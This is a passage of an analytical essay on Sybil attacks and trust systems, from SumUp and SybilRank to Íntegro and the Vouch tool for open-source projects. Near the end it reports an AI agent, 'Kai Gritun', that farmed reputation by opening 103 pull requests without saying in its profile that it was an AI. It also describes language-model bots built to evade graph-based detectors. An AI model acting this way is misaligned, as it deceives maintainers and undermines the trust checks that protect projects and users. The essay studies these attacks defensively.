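An attack edge that the tickets don't reach can carry only one vote. Since few users vote on any one item, the tickets cover only a small part of the network, and a randomly placed attack edge will probably lie outside it. Tran and colleagues prove that the expected number of bogus votes is then close to one per attack edge. SybilLimit, an earlier defence of the same general kind, would let through 10 to 30 per attack edge in a network of a million users. In simulations on the YouTube and Flickr social networks, SumUp accepted about one bogus vote per attack edge and collected over 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted.

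SumUp's guarantee holds only on average, so an attacker with a link close to the collector can still cast a sizeable fraction of all the votes. SumUp therefore lets the collector report bad votes, and each report adds a penalty to every link on the path to the bad voter. Penalising the voter alone would be useless, because the attacker could replace that voter with another fake identity.

SumUp also assumes that people link only to those they know offline. If links as cheap as the Facebook connections described earlier served as trust links, an attacker could buy 4,000 bogus votes for about $104, which is more votes than 99% of popular articles on the news site Digg had. When Tran and colleagues ran SumUp on Digg's voting records, it flagged hundreds of popular articles as suspicious. They checked some of these by hand, and at least half of those showed strong evidence of a Sybil attack.

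### Why every defence needs a starting point

All the rules that did well in these examples began from a seed or a trusted collector, and in 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that such a starting point is necessary. A reputation function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, so renaming the accounts changes nothing. They showed that no symmetric function is sybilproof, except trivial ones that give everybody the same score.

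The proof, which Tang outlines, has the attacker copy the entire network:

1. Take any graph in which Rosa's account ranks highest and the attacker's account M ranks lower.
2. M creates one Sybil for every other account and links the Sybils to each other, and to M, in the same pattern as the originals.
3. The new graph has two identical halves that meet at M. Exchanging every original with its copy leaves the pattern of links unchanged.
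4. Because the scores depend only on that pattern, Rosa's copy must have the same score as Rosa. M controls the copy, so the attacker now has an account that ranks level with the best.

Loiseau (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem in *Network Economics*, lecture slides based on a survey chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami. In this version, a symmetric function fails even if attackers can add only one extra account.

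A seed defeats the copying attack because M can copy the seed's links but can't make the copy a seed. Traupman, in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, calls full personalisation, in which each user gets their own set of scores, "a necessary condition for a sybilproof reputation system". It isn't sufficient, as M still doubled its score under EigenTrust, which has seeds.

Whether a seeded rule counts as sybilproof also depends on what the attacker wants. A rule is value-sybilproof if nobody can raise their own score by creating Sybils, which matters when a site gives privileges to everyone above a threshold. It is rank-sybilproof if nobody can use Sybils to overtake an account that ranked above them, which matters when a site shows a ranked list.

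Under max-flow trust, an attacker can't use Sybils to raise its own score, but it can use them to raise its rank. Suppose a newcomer, Kim, has a link of capacity 1 from M and another of capacity 0.5 from H. Kim scores 1.5 and M scores 1. If M moves its link from Kim to a Sybil that nobody else trusts, Kim's score falls to 0.5 and M ranks above Kim. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) describe max-flow as rank-sybilproof too, because no Sybil can outscore its creator, but this reasoning doesn't account for the harm that M can do to others.

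PathRank, which ranks accounts by their shortest path from the seed, protects both. M can't shorten its own path by adding Sybils behind itself. M can lengthen another account's path only if M lies on that path, in which case M was already nearer to the seed.

| Rule | Can M raise its own score? | Can M overtake an account ranked above it? | What do M's Sybils score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrust | Yes, up to a limit | Yes | A limited total |
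| Max-flow, one flow per account | No | Yes | As much as M, each |
| PathRank | No | No | Nearly as much as M, each |

PathRank gets its security by ignoring most of the graph, so an account with one short path from the seed ranks as high as an account with fifty. Tang finds a general trade-off, in which reputation systems tend to become easier to manipulate as they use more of the available information.

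The last column of the table is the most worrying for anyone who reads posts or counts replies. Under max-flow and PathRank, M gains nothing for its own account but gets ten more accounts with respectable scores. Tran and colleagues make this point about sybilproof rules in general. Someone with forty such accounts can still use them to post forty replies about a carbon monoxide alarm.

### When trust can be spent

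In some networks, a good score gives an account access to resources. Peers in a file-sharing network, for example, may upload only to others who have contributed, so a Sybil with a positive score is valuable in itself because it can download files for its owner. Seuken and Parkes studied this kind of system, which they call an accounting mechanism. It records who has done how much work for whom and gives each account a score for its net contribution.

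Their result in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms* (Seuken and Parkes, 2011) rests on four conditions that look harmless:

- An account with no dealings doesn't affect anyone else's score.
- Renaming the accounts doesn't change the scores.
- A single good report from a trusted account can raise a stranger's score.
- Nobody can gain by lying about their own dealings.

Any mechanism that meets all four, they argued, allows a "strongly beneficial" attack, in which the attacker can receive unlimited work for each unit he does. Suppose Bob has done ten units of work for Alice, so she trusts his reports. A stranger, Kate, works for Bob, and he reports it truthfully. Alice's mechanism raises Kate's score, and Alice does some work for her. But Bob could have invented a Sybil and reported the same work from it. Alice's mechanism can't distinguish the Sybil from Kate, so Alice would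 work for the Sybil too, even though Bob had done no extra work.

Stannat and colleagues pointed out that this argument ignores the ten units of work Bob had to do before Alice would listen to him. Once that work is counted, a Sybil that takes out one unit gets Bob much less than he put in. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction.

The impossibility result holds again if we also assume that adding a second Sybil beside the first doesn't lower the first one's score. Each new Sybil then earns as much as the last, while Bob still puts in only ten units, so his return grows without limit. Max-flow trust has this weakness when it calculates a separate flow for each account.

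*Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (Seuken and Parkes, 2014) already counts the attacker's initial work, and it attributes the problem to how much trust Bob can pass on. Unlimited exploitation is unavoidable if Bob can recommend any number of strangers and Alice will work for all of them, but it can be avoided if his recommendations draw on a limited budget. In one of the paper's designs, each unit of work Alice does on Bob's recommendation uses up some of the credit he earned with her, and she stops acting on his reports when that credit runs out.

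A smaller attack still works against that design, because Bob can spend his credit on a Sybil instead of a real stranger. Seuken and Parkes show how to stop this by lowering Bob's score whenever someone he recommended receives work. But then an honest Bob has a reason not to recommend Kate, because his score drops when she receives work. They prove that no mechanism meeting their basic conditions can allow even limited transitive trust while also giving no reward for dishonest reports and protecting completely against Sybils.

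For online content, Alice's work is reading. If Ruth can forward any number of strangers' posts without reducing Alice's willingness to read them, that one friendship can expose Alice to an unlimited supply. People informally limit this, since they soon stop reading what a friend forwards if it is rubbish every day. An AI assistant that forwards posts under Ruth's name uses up some of her friends' willingness to read what she sends, perhaps without her noticing.

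### MeritRank: limiting the gain

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture that no reputation system can simultaneously score every kind of contribution, do without trusted authorities, and resist Sybil attacks completely. Their system, *MeritRank*, gives up complete resistance. It requires only that the reputation an attacker gains through Sybils stay below some fixed multiple of the reputation he earned honestly, however many Sybils he creates.

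It adds two main discounts to an ordinary reputation score. One ends the random walk with a fixed probability at every step, which stops a long chain of Sybils from collecting much reputation. When that probability is 0.4, as in several tests by Nasrulin and colleagues, only about 8% of walks survive five steps. The other discount reduces an account's score by a chosen percentage when nearly all the walks that reach it pass through one particular account, as they do for M's Sybils.

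They tested the method on three years of activity from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that manages a cryptocurrency, with 2,057 participants. The test was demanding because the attacker was one of the ten most reputable members and repeated the attack every week. Together, the two discounts limited the attacker's gain, and the one for accounts reachable by a single route distorted other scores less than the second discount did. A third discount, for old feedback, made things worse because it gave more weight to recent activity, and an attacker can always produce new Sybils.

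The single-route discount will also hurt some honest people, because a newcomer who knows only one member looks the same as a Sybil until a second member gets to know them.

### When an honest account is reliable only for some messages

These guarantees depend on a simple model of an account, and AI strains it in three places.

In the model, each account is either honest or controlled by the attacker. The mathematics doesn't require anyone to be malicious, and Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, aims to limit the damage from each "malicious or incompetent user". An account with an unreliable assistant would count as incompetent. But in Christiano's model, a user decides whether to deal with another user at all, while Alice wants to keep dealing with Ruth and know which of Ruth's messages to believe.

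Suppose Ruth sends Alice 100 messages in a month. She writes 80 herself, about things she has seen, and 76 of them are right. Her assistant writes the other 20, which summarise strangers' posts, and 12 of those are right. In total, 88 of the 100 messages are right, so an accurate trust score for her account is 0.88. That is too low for her own messages, which score 0.95, and much too high for the summaries, which score 0.60.

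If Alice acts on anything from an account that scores above 0.8, she will act on all 20 summaries, including the 8 wrong ones. If the assistant then sends 100 summaries a month of the same quality, Ruth's record falls to 136 out of 180, or 0.76, and Alice starts to ignore everything from her, including messages that are still right 95% of the time. The score is accurate in both months, but Alice makes bad decisions by relying on it.

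The flow guarantee still holds. If Alice's link to Ruth has capacity 1, Ruth's account and everything behind it can contribute at most one unit of support to any claim, even if an attacker writes every post the assistant summarises and has forty Sybils reply to each one. Alice only has to count her link to Ruth as a possible attack edge. But the limit applies equally to Ruth's eyewitness reports and the attacker's made-up claims, so it can't help Alice tell them apart.

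Penalties make the problem worse. Under SumUp's default settings, each bad vote that arrives over a link of capacity 1 adds one point to the link's penalty, and the system removes the link once its penalty exceeds five. If Alice applied the same rule to messages, the 8 wrong summaries alone would cut Ruth off within a month. An attacker could silence Ruth by feeding her assistant false stories.

Trust algorithms also assume that a link expresses its holder's judgement. EigenTrust's ratings were based on whether people got the files they wanted. If an assistant accepts friend requests or rates other accounts on its owner's behalf, the links record the assistant's judgement, and thousands of accounts may share the same assistant and therefore its mistakes. The assumption was already unreliable for people, as the Facebook users who befriended bots showed, but careless people tend to make different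 mistakes.

A shared assistant could create many attack edges without the attacker making any new friends. In the small example, suppose H is honest but uses an assistant that repeats one of M's invented posts as true. For that claim, H's link with capacity 3 works as an attack edge alongside M's link with capacity 1, so all the trust the seed gives out supports a falsehood. If a third of the accounts in a network use an assistant that the same post can fool, they may all vouch for it at once. SumUp's limit of about one bogus vote per attack edge would still hold, but it would offer little protection because there would be so many attack edges.

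Finally, these algorithms score accounts, but Alice's question is about a message. SumUp comes closest to scoring content because it counts votes on a particular article. But it counts each voter separately even when their evidence comes from the same source, so forty honest people who all relied on the same AI summary would count as forty votes.

A partial remedy is to treat Ruth as two accounts, one for what she writes and one for what her assistant writes. Alice's software could then give the first a score of 0.95 and the second 0.6. Ruth would technically be creating a Sybil, though an openly labelled one, and a rule that shares one flow among all accounts could limit the two together to her original capacity. The remedy works only if Ruth or her software labels each message correctly, and she may not remember which parts of a message she wrote. Even with perfect labels, Alice could infer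 from a score of 0.6 only that about 12 of the 20 summaries are right, not whether the one about her alarm is.

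## Tuenti: finding fake accounts from the shape of the friendship network

The staff of a social network want to know which accounts are fake, a narrower question than Alice's, and they can see every friendship on the site. In 2011 Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, employed 14 people full-time to look for fake accounts by hand. They received about 16,000 user reports a day about abusive accounts and photos, but only about 5% of the reported accounts were fake. Tuenti therefore tried ranking its accounts by their position in the friendship network.

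### Why short walks rarely reach fake accounts

The method goes back to *SybilGuard* (2006), by Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues. It assumes that honest people form a well-connected region, where the endpoint of a random walk along friendships soon depends very little on where the walk started. It also assumes that attack edges, the friendships between honest and fake accounts, are scarce however many accounts an attacker creates. A short walk from an honest account will then probably end at another honest account, because it can reach the fakes only through an attack edge.

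Yu, in *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, gives a bound on the risk. If there are n honest accounts and g attack edges, a walk of w steps from a random honest account crosses an attack edge with probability at most

g × w / n

With a million honest accounts and 500 attack edges, a ten-step walk from an honest account crosses an attack edge at most 0.5% of the time on average, wherever the attacker places the edges. But if nine of an honest account's ten friends are fake, walks from that account will usually reach a fake account.

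SybilGuard needed much longer walks, because one account accepts another only if their walks meet. In a simulated network of a million accounts, the walks had to be 1,906 steps long. Each account forwards walks by a fixed rule, so all walks that cross the same attack edge follow the same path afterwards and differ only in how far along it they get. An attacker can use each position on the path for one fake, so each attack edge can let in nearly 2,000 fakes.

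SybilLimit replaces the long walk with thousands of short ones and compares only where they end. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues found that it accepted about 10 fakes per attack edge in networks of around a million users, and about 20 in a smaller network of research co-authors. That is a little better than the 10 to 30 that Tran and colleagues gave for a million users. There is little room for improvement, because an attacker can attach a few fakes to each attack edge without noticeably changing the network's shape.

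### SybilRank, step by step

SybilGuard and SybilLimit let one user check one stranger, but Tuenti wanted a list of suspects. In 2012, Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, described SybilRank, which produces such a list:

1. Staff check some accounts by hand and choose real ones as seeds. The program divides a fixed amount of trust equally among them.
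2. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends, and receives a share from each of them.
3. The program stops after about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts. Using base 2, that is about 23 rounds for Tuenti's 11 million accounts.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends.
5. It ranks the accounts by the result, and staff inspect them from the bottom up.

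Cao and colleagues give an example with five real accounts, four fakes and one attack edge. Two seeds start with 324 units of trust each, and the program stops after four rounds.

| Account | Friends | Trust after four rounds | Trust per friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real (seed) | 3 | 131 | 43.7 |
| Real (seed) | 2 | 93 | 46.5 |
| Real | 3 | 144 | 48.0 |
| Real | 2 | 92 | 46.0 |
| Real, with a fake friend | 3 | 90 | 30.0 |
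| Fake, with a real friend | 3 | 54 | 18.0 |
| Fake | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Fake | 3 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Fake | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |

Every real account scores higher than every fake. If the rounds continued, trust would keep flowing across the attack edge until all nine accounts had 27 units per friend, and the ranking could no longer separate real accounts from fakes.

Because of the division in step 4, an account's score is the average of its friends' scores in the previous round. The best-placed fake scores 18 because, one round earlier, its real friend scored 42 and its two fake friends scored 6 each. Fakes that mostly befriend each other therefore hold each other's scores down. Under EigenTrust, however, such links can raise their scores, and so can being close to a seed.

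If an attacker places g attack edges at random around a well-connected honest region, the number of fakes that outrank real accounts is guaranteed to be at most proportional to g × log n, or log n per attack edge. The theorem doesn't give the constant, but SybilLimit has a bound of the same form, which came to about ten fakes per attack edge in its experiments on large networks.

### What Tuenti's staff found

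Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the complete Tuenti network from August 2011, which had 1.4 billion friendships. They first used software to find communities in the network, including 25 with more than 100,000 members each. They then placed seeds in many of the communities, because real users in a community with few outside links might otherwise have received too little trust. Choosing the seeds took only about 100 inspections.

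The 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts were all fake. Inspectors then checked 100 random accounts from each band of 50,000. Nearly all the accounts checked in the lowest band were fake, and about 90% of the lowest 200,000 warranted suspension. Above that, the share dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to 10%. Cao and colleagues estimate that staff could review the lowest 200,000 in 570 hours and find about 180,000 fakes. Finding as many through user reports would take about 10,300 hours.

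This was a large practical gain, but 90% is the share of low-ranked accounts that were fake, and it doesn't show how many of Tuenti's fakes the method missed. Cao and colleagues estimated that number but could not publish it because Tuenti considered it confidential.

Conditions at Tuenti also suited the method. The site was invitation-only, so every fake was linked to at least the account that had invited it. Of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts, 80% had ten friends or fewer. Before running SybilRank, the team cut links from accounts with extremely many friends, since some of these were well-maintained fakes, and set aside the newest accounts. The result is good evidence that SybilRank finds mass-produced fakes with few friends.

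### The fake accounts on Renren

Fakes on Renren, a Chinese social network with 220 million users, had many more friends who were real users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) studied 667,723 fake accounts that Renren had caught over several years. Most were not friends with any other fake (the paper puts the share at 80% in one place and over 70% in another). The 63,541 fakes in the largest connected group had 134,941 friendships with each other and 9,848,881 with real users, or about 155 attack edges per fake.

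Attackers could buy software, in one case for $37, that sent friend requests to popular users, who accept strangers more readily. Renren users accepted only 26% of requests from fakes, compared with 79% of those from real people, but a fake that sends hundreds of requests still gains many friends. Most friendships between fakes were probably accidental, because the software sometimes picked a fake that had become popular, and fakes accept almost every request.

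Yang and colleagues concluded that detectors such as SybilRank would not find these accounts, because the fakes did not form tight clusters. Cao and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that SybilRank needs attack edges to be scarce but doesn't need fakes to cluster. They are right, but that doesn't help on Renren, where attack edges were plentiful. And a fake with no fake friends gets the average of its real friends' scores, so it ranks among them even if it has only one friend.

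Behaviour was a more reliable sign of the Renren fakes. Yang and colleagues tested a simple rule that flagged an account if it sent more than 20 friend requests in a set period, fewer than half were accepted, and its friends hardly knew one another. On a sample of 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real accounts, the rule caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. Renren used a version of this rule to ban nearly 100,000 accounts in about six months. The rule might have worked less well against the 2011 Facebook bots, because they approached friends of friends, who accepted more often and were more likely to know one another.

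### Íntegro: giving less weight to careless users' friendships

Boshmaf and colleagues built Íntegro on the assumption that fakes may have many real friends, and it tries to predict who those friends are. At Tuenti, they trained a classifier on 60,000 real users who had received friend requests from known fakes. Half of these users had accepted. The classifier used 14 readily available facts about each user. Given one user who had accepted a fake and one who had refused, it rated the first as more at risk 76% of the time.

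An attacker can redesign a fake's profile but has little control over the habits of the people it approaches, so this classifier should be harder to fool than one that looks for fakes directly. Íntegro uses its predictions to weight each friendship:

weight = min(1, 2 × (1 − p))

Here p is the higher of the two friends' predicted probabilities of accepting a fake account. If p is 0.95, the friendship has a weight of 0.1. If p is 0.5 or less, the weight is 1. Íntegro then spreads trust as SybilRank does, but in proportion to the weights. Its guarantee has the same form, but uses the total weight of the attack edges instead of their number. An uninformative classifier that gave every user a probability of 0.5 would make Íntegro identical to SybilRank.

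Boshmaf and colleagues compared the two systems on Tuenti's network of daily active users in February 2014. Of the 20,000 accounts each system ranked lowest, about 95% were fake for Íntegro and 43% for SybilRank. Staff could inspect 20,000 accounts in about 67 hours and would find about 19,000 fakes using Íntegro's ranking or 8,600 using SybilRank's. The percentages are estimates from samples of 100 accounts, so SybilRank's could be off by about ten points either way, which is much smaller than the gap between the systems.

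SybilRank did much worse than in 2011 because it ranked fakes with many real friends too high. Some of the fakes it missed had more than 300 friends, while the average user had 254. Íntegro ranked them lower because its classifier had recognised most of the people who had befriended them. Boshmaf and colleagues also note that the 2011 test, unlike the 2014 one, trimmed the links of accounts with more than 800 friends and used a network with many dormant accounts. The dormant accounts probably mattered more, since the well-connected fakes of 2014 had at most 539 friends and trimming would not have affected them.

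Íntegro can miss a fake account that has many careless friends but no fake ones. It scores an account by a weighted average of its friends' scores, so equally low weights give the same average as equally high ones. The system corrects for this when an account's weights add up to less than 1, which keeps down the score of a fake with one or two careless friends. But a fake with 150 such friends at 0.1 each has a total weight of 15, and if it has no fake friends, it will score about as well as the people it fooled. Íntegro should therefore work best when fakes also befriend each other. Many at Tuenti did, and in the team's test on Facebook data all 65 fakes were friends with one another. The typical Renren fake would probably escape detection.

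Both systems also set aside new accounts, because real newcomers have few friends. When Tuenti's staff checked 100 new accounts, six were fake, and the most successful of these had already befriended 103 real users.

### From hundreds of attack edges to a fixed share of all accounts

The table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens in a network of a million real accounts, assuming each attack edge lets in ten fakes and the method accepts all the real accounts.

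| Attack edges | As a share of real accounts | Fakes let in | Fakes among accepted accounts | Maximum chance that a ten-step walk crosses an attack edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 9% | 10% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 500,000 | 33% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 50% | 100% |

The protection is excellent with a few hundred attack edges, but with 100,000, fakes can make up half the accepted accounts, and the limit on where walks end up no longer rules anything out. That many attack edges would cost $2,600 at the old market price.

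A larger network doesn't help if attack edges grow along with it. The number of fakes let in per attack edge rises with log n, so 10 per edge at a million accounts becomes about 15 at a billion. If attack edges stay at 10% of real accounts, there are as many fakes let in as real accounts at a million, and three for every two real accounts at a billion.

SybilRank's simulations show a similar decline. Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. With 1,500 attack edges, a random real account outranked a random fake only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Renren, the largest group had 9.8 million attack edges, so at ten fakes per edge the guarantee would allow 98 million fakes. The group had 63,541, so the guarantee could have held without excluding any of them.

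### AI-run accounts with real friends

Cao and colleagues designed SybilRank for fakes that attackers create and maintain at low cost and that are "thus unable to befriend many real users". Language models weaken that assumption, because a cheap program can now keep up conversations with hundreds of people. Cao and colleagues suggested that a network could count only strong friendships, which would exclude those where someone accepted a stranger's request and then forgot about it. But the week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues suggests that a model can cultivate strong friendships too. An AI-run account with 200 real friends and no fake ones would get the average of those 200 users' scores, and SybilRank would rank it as an ordinary user.

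Many recent detectors combine text, profiles and links, often using graph neural networks trained on labelled examples to recognise fake accounts and their connections. *CSC* (2026) proposes a detector for cases where these signals conflict, since a bot may write like a person but have suspicious links or a suspicious profile. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) warns that bots run by language models adapt both their language and behaviour, which undermines detectors built on fixed features.

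Links may not remain a reliable signal either. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that existing language-model botnets are poorly connected, which helps graph-based detectors catch them. They also report that detection gets much worse when the bots' links resemble those of human users. They tested only 1,000 simulated bots, so the study shows that current detectors can fail, but not how common such botnets are.

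Human inspection has also become less reliable. Tuenti's inspectors compared profile photos with stated ages, read posts and looked at people's friends. The choice of seeds and the percentages reported for both systems depended on such judgements. A model can now write a plausible history of posts, so an inspector might approve an AI-run account and even make it a seed. Dividing the initial trust among many seeds would limit the damage if most of the others were real.

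### Real accounts with AI-written posts

Ruth's account is still genuine when her assistant writes her posts. She is a real person with real friends, so SybilRank would correctly rank her among them. Her friendship with Alice isn't an attack edge in the sense these systems use, and changing who writes her messages doesn't change the shape of the network.

A detector that relies on writing style could mistake Ruth for a bot. A site that suspended everyone whose posts appeared to come from a model would remove many real people, and Cao and colleagues note that users react very badly to wrongful suspensions. Links and friend-request habits are fairer evidence because they can show that an account is probably real even when a model writes all its posts.

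Íntegro's weights come closer to what a site would need for accounts like Ruth's. If her assistant accepted every friend request, the classifier might rate her friendships as weak evidence that her contacts are real and reduce their weight without treating her as a fake. But the lower weight would apply to all her friendships, including her twenty-year one with Alice.

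## Vouch: open-source projects ask people to vouch for contributors

Tuenti had to use friendships to guess which accounts were real, though people had formed those friendships for all sorts of reasons. Some open-source software projects now require someone they already trust to vouch explicitly for a stranger before the stranger can submit code.

An open-source project publishes its code, usually on the website GitHub, and by custom lets anyone propose a change, called a pull request. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reviews the pull request and merges it into the project or rejects it. Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp and creator of the terminal program Ghostty, wanted a check before that review, so he created Vouch, a tool that can close pull requests from people nobody has vouched for. Willison (2026), in *Vouch*, noted its release on 7 February 2026.

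### Effort used to be the filter

Hashimoto gives his reasons for Vouch in its documentation. The effort of understanding a project's code, writing a change and submitting it used to put off most unqualified people, and this was enough for his own projects for more than 20 years. AI tools now let people produce plausible changes with "little to no true understanding", so submitting a change no longer shows that someone worked on it.

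Reviewing a change takes as long as ever. *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* (Shigeoka, 2026) quotes Ashley Wolf of GitHub: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, 2026) describes the same problem with security reports. By the time curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its cash rewards for these reports in January 2026, fewer than 5% of the reports submitted for a reward were valid.

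Automated tests don't replace the old filter. The founder of tldraw, a drawing toolkit, had been using an AI command to turn small oddities into issues, which are public descriptions of things to fix. Outsiders gave those issues to their own AI agents and submitted the resulting code. According to Shigeoka, the code passed the project's tests but ignored its design, and the submitters couldn't explain it.

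Hashimoto says in *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation* (Hashimoto, 2026) that he uses AI heavily, and most of Ghostty's maintainers use it daily. He objects to people who ask others to review code that they themselves haven't understood or checked, not to AI itself. Vouch therefore admits or refuses people rather than trying to detect AI-written code.

### From a comment to a line in a text file

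At Ghostty, the process works like this:

1. A newcomer opens a public discussion, describing what they want to change and why. The rules ask them to keep it short and to write it themselves, without AI.
2. A maintainer who approves replies with the comment "!vouch". The software then adds the newcomer's username to a plain-text file stored with the project's code.
3. When someone opens a pull request, the software looks up the author in the file. If the name isn't there, it closes the pull request automatically.

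A maintainer can also denounce someone, with or without giving a reason, which puts a minus sign in front of the username. The documentation gives "Submitted AI slop" as an example of a reason. Everyone is therefore vouched, denounced or unknown. A project can choose a milder setting that blocks only people it has denounced, but this does little against Sybils, because a denounced person can come back under a new name.

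Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), a copy of the documentation from mid-February, says that, by default, only people with certain powers over a project's code or issues can vouch for others. A later update, which Hashimoto announced under the name mitchellh, lets a project name its vouchers in a separate list. An ordinary vouched contributor can't vouch for anyone else, so an attacker who gets one account accepted can't use it to admit more. This prevents the chain reaction that Douceur described, at least until one of the attacker's accounts earns a maintainer's powers.

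Vouch doesn't check bots or collaborators with write access, who can already change the code directly. The exemption for bots is presumably meant for tools that projects install on purpose, such as those that update outdated components. It depends on how GitHub classifies the account, so an AI agent using an ordinary account doesn't count as a bot. Exempting collaborators is also reasonable, since they could bypass the check anyway. But it means that Vouch offers no protection if somebody steals a collaborator's account or the collaborator lets an agent use it.

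### Sharing lists between projects

A project can also configure Vouch to read other projects' lists. Posting as mitchellh, Hashimoto said he hoped that projects with shared values would form a web of trust, so that a decision in one would have "ripple effects" in others. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* points out that contributors then wouldn't need a new vouch for every project. In PGP's web of trust, Alice chose each of her judges, but a project that reads another's list accepts as a judge everyone who can add to that list.

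Suppose three projects, Kettle, Lantern and Harbour, read one another's lists of vouched contributors. An account called Pat writes a friendly introduction at Kettle, and a busy maintainer vouches for it without looking further. Pat then opens pull requests at Lantern and Harbour. The software finds Pat on Kettle's list and lets both pull requests through, though nobody at either project has dealt with Pat.

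Suppose each project vouches for 100 newcomers a year. Lantern and Harbour each vouch for one bad contributor, while Kettle is careless and vouches for ten. If the projects share their lists, Lantern admits twelve bad contributors a year instead of one. It also gains up to 189 good contributors from the other two lists, so sharing may still be worthwhile. But an attacker will apply to whichever project is easiest to fool, and Kettle will probably vouch for more bad contributors once people know that its vouches also work elsewhere.

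Exclusion spreads in the same way. Suppose Sam has contributed to all three projects for years, then quarrels with a maintainer at Harbour, who denounces him. If Lantern and Kettle treat Harbour's denouncements as their own, Sam can no longer contribute to any of them. He may not know why, because maintainers don't have to give a reason. When the lists disagree, somebody has to decide which entry counts. If denouncements take priority, one angry maintainer can exclude Sam everywhere, but giving vouches priority lets one careless maintainer override everybody else's warnings about Pat. Denouncements also hurt honest people more than attackers, because Pat can open a new account, while Sam's reputation is tied to his own name.

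A sensible compromise would be to let vouches pass between projects but treat another project's denouncement only as a reason for a person to check. A project could also require vouches from two lists, much as GnuPG requires several signatures from people Alice only partly trusts. That would have kept Pat out of Lantern, unless Harbour had added Pat merely because Kettle had. The file format lets a maintainer add a note after a username, such as the reason for the vouch, but has no separate field for who vouched. A maintainer could read the note or look for the original comment, but software that checks only the usernames would count Kettle's opinion twice if Harbour had copied it.

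### Weighting vouches by a project's stars

The lists are public, so anyone can combine them. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* (rosslazer, 2026) describes a program that collects every list it can find on GitHub and gives each person a score. A vouch counts for more if it comes from a project with more stars, which GitHub users award with a click. The planned next step was to let projects use these scores to approve contributors automatically.

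The commenter chabad360 raised two objections. Someone could create many projects, give them fake stars and have them vouch for the same account. A small contribution to a famous project would also earn a much higher score than a large contribution to an obscure one, which would draw help away from small projects.

It's hard to fix both problems at once. The index reportedly uses the logarithm of the star count, which reduces the advantage of famous projects. If a vouch is worth the natural logarithm of a project's stars, one from a project with 60,000 stars is worth 11.0 and one from a project with ten stars is worth 2.3. An attacker could then invent five projects with ten fake stars each, and their vouches would total 11.5, more than the famous project's. If a vouch were worth the star count, the attacker would need more than 60,000 fake stars, but contributors to small projects would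 have almost no score.

chabad360 suggested a method more like PageRank that rewards vouches from many different projects, and rosslazer liked the idea. But an attacker can invent different projects too, and Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out any sybilproof score that relies only on the pattern of vouches. Vouch's original design is safer here because each project chooses whose lists to read, which gives it a starting point that an attacker can't create for himself.

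### Kai Gritun

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson, who maintains the PouchDB database, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender said it was an autonomous AI agent with "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", a popular agent program. It offered to work on PouchDB and to "start small to prove quality".

Socket, the security company Lawson works for, looked into the account. According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), Socket found that the account dated from 1 February and had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within days (a repository holds the code of one project). Of these projects, 22 had accepted its work, in 23 commits, or recorded changes. These projects included well-known tools for JavaScript and cloud software. The GitHub profile didn't mention that Kai Gritun was an AI, and Lawson knew only because the email said so. The agent also advertised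 paid help with setting up OpenClaw.

Socket called this reputation farming, or generating activity to look trustworthy. It found nothing malicious in the code, and human reviewers had approved it. The projects got some free improvements, and each could reasonably accept a good change from a stranger. The risk comes when someone treats those 23 commits as evidence about the account, because a reviewer who merges a small fix has judged only the fix, not who is behind the account or what they will do next.

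The email's main credential, six or more commits accepted at OpenClaw, doesn't match Socket's count. If 22 projects accepted 23 commits between them, none could have accepted more than two. Socket may have left OpenClaw out, or the agent may have exaggerated. Most maintainers who got such an email wouldn't have time to find out.

### How this compares with the xz backdoor

The usual comparison is with "Jia Tan", a fictitious developer who took two years to become a maintainer of XZ. Whoever used that name then added a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. It was discovered by accident in 2024. *The Risk Isn't Rogue AI. It's Plausible AI* puts the whole effort at two and a half years. Socket argues that agents can now build the same reputation much faster.

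I think that goes too far on this evidence. Kai Gritun had roughly one accepted change in each of 22 projects, while Jia Tan worked patiently on a single project and gained enough standing to put malicious code into its releases. Few maintainers would hand over that kind of control because of one small fix. The case does show that an agent can collect minor credentials in dozens of places at once.

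Shared vouch lists would make such minor credentials more valuable. If one of the 22 projects had vouched for Kai Gritun after merging its change, every project that read that list would have let its pull requests through. The policy at Godot Engine (2026), which makes software for building games, avoids this by relying on direct trust. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs a maintainer's explicit permission to add a feature or reorganise much of the code, but can still fix bugs and improve the documentation. Under such a rule, Kai Gritun would have been a newcomer in all 22 projects. Godot also decided to ban autonomous agents, but the limit on newcomers would still slow an agent that didn't admit to being one.

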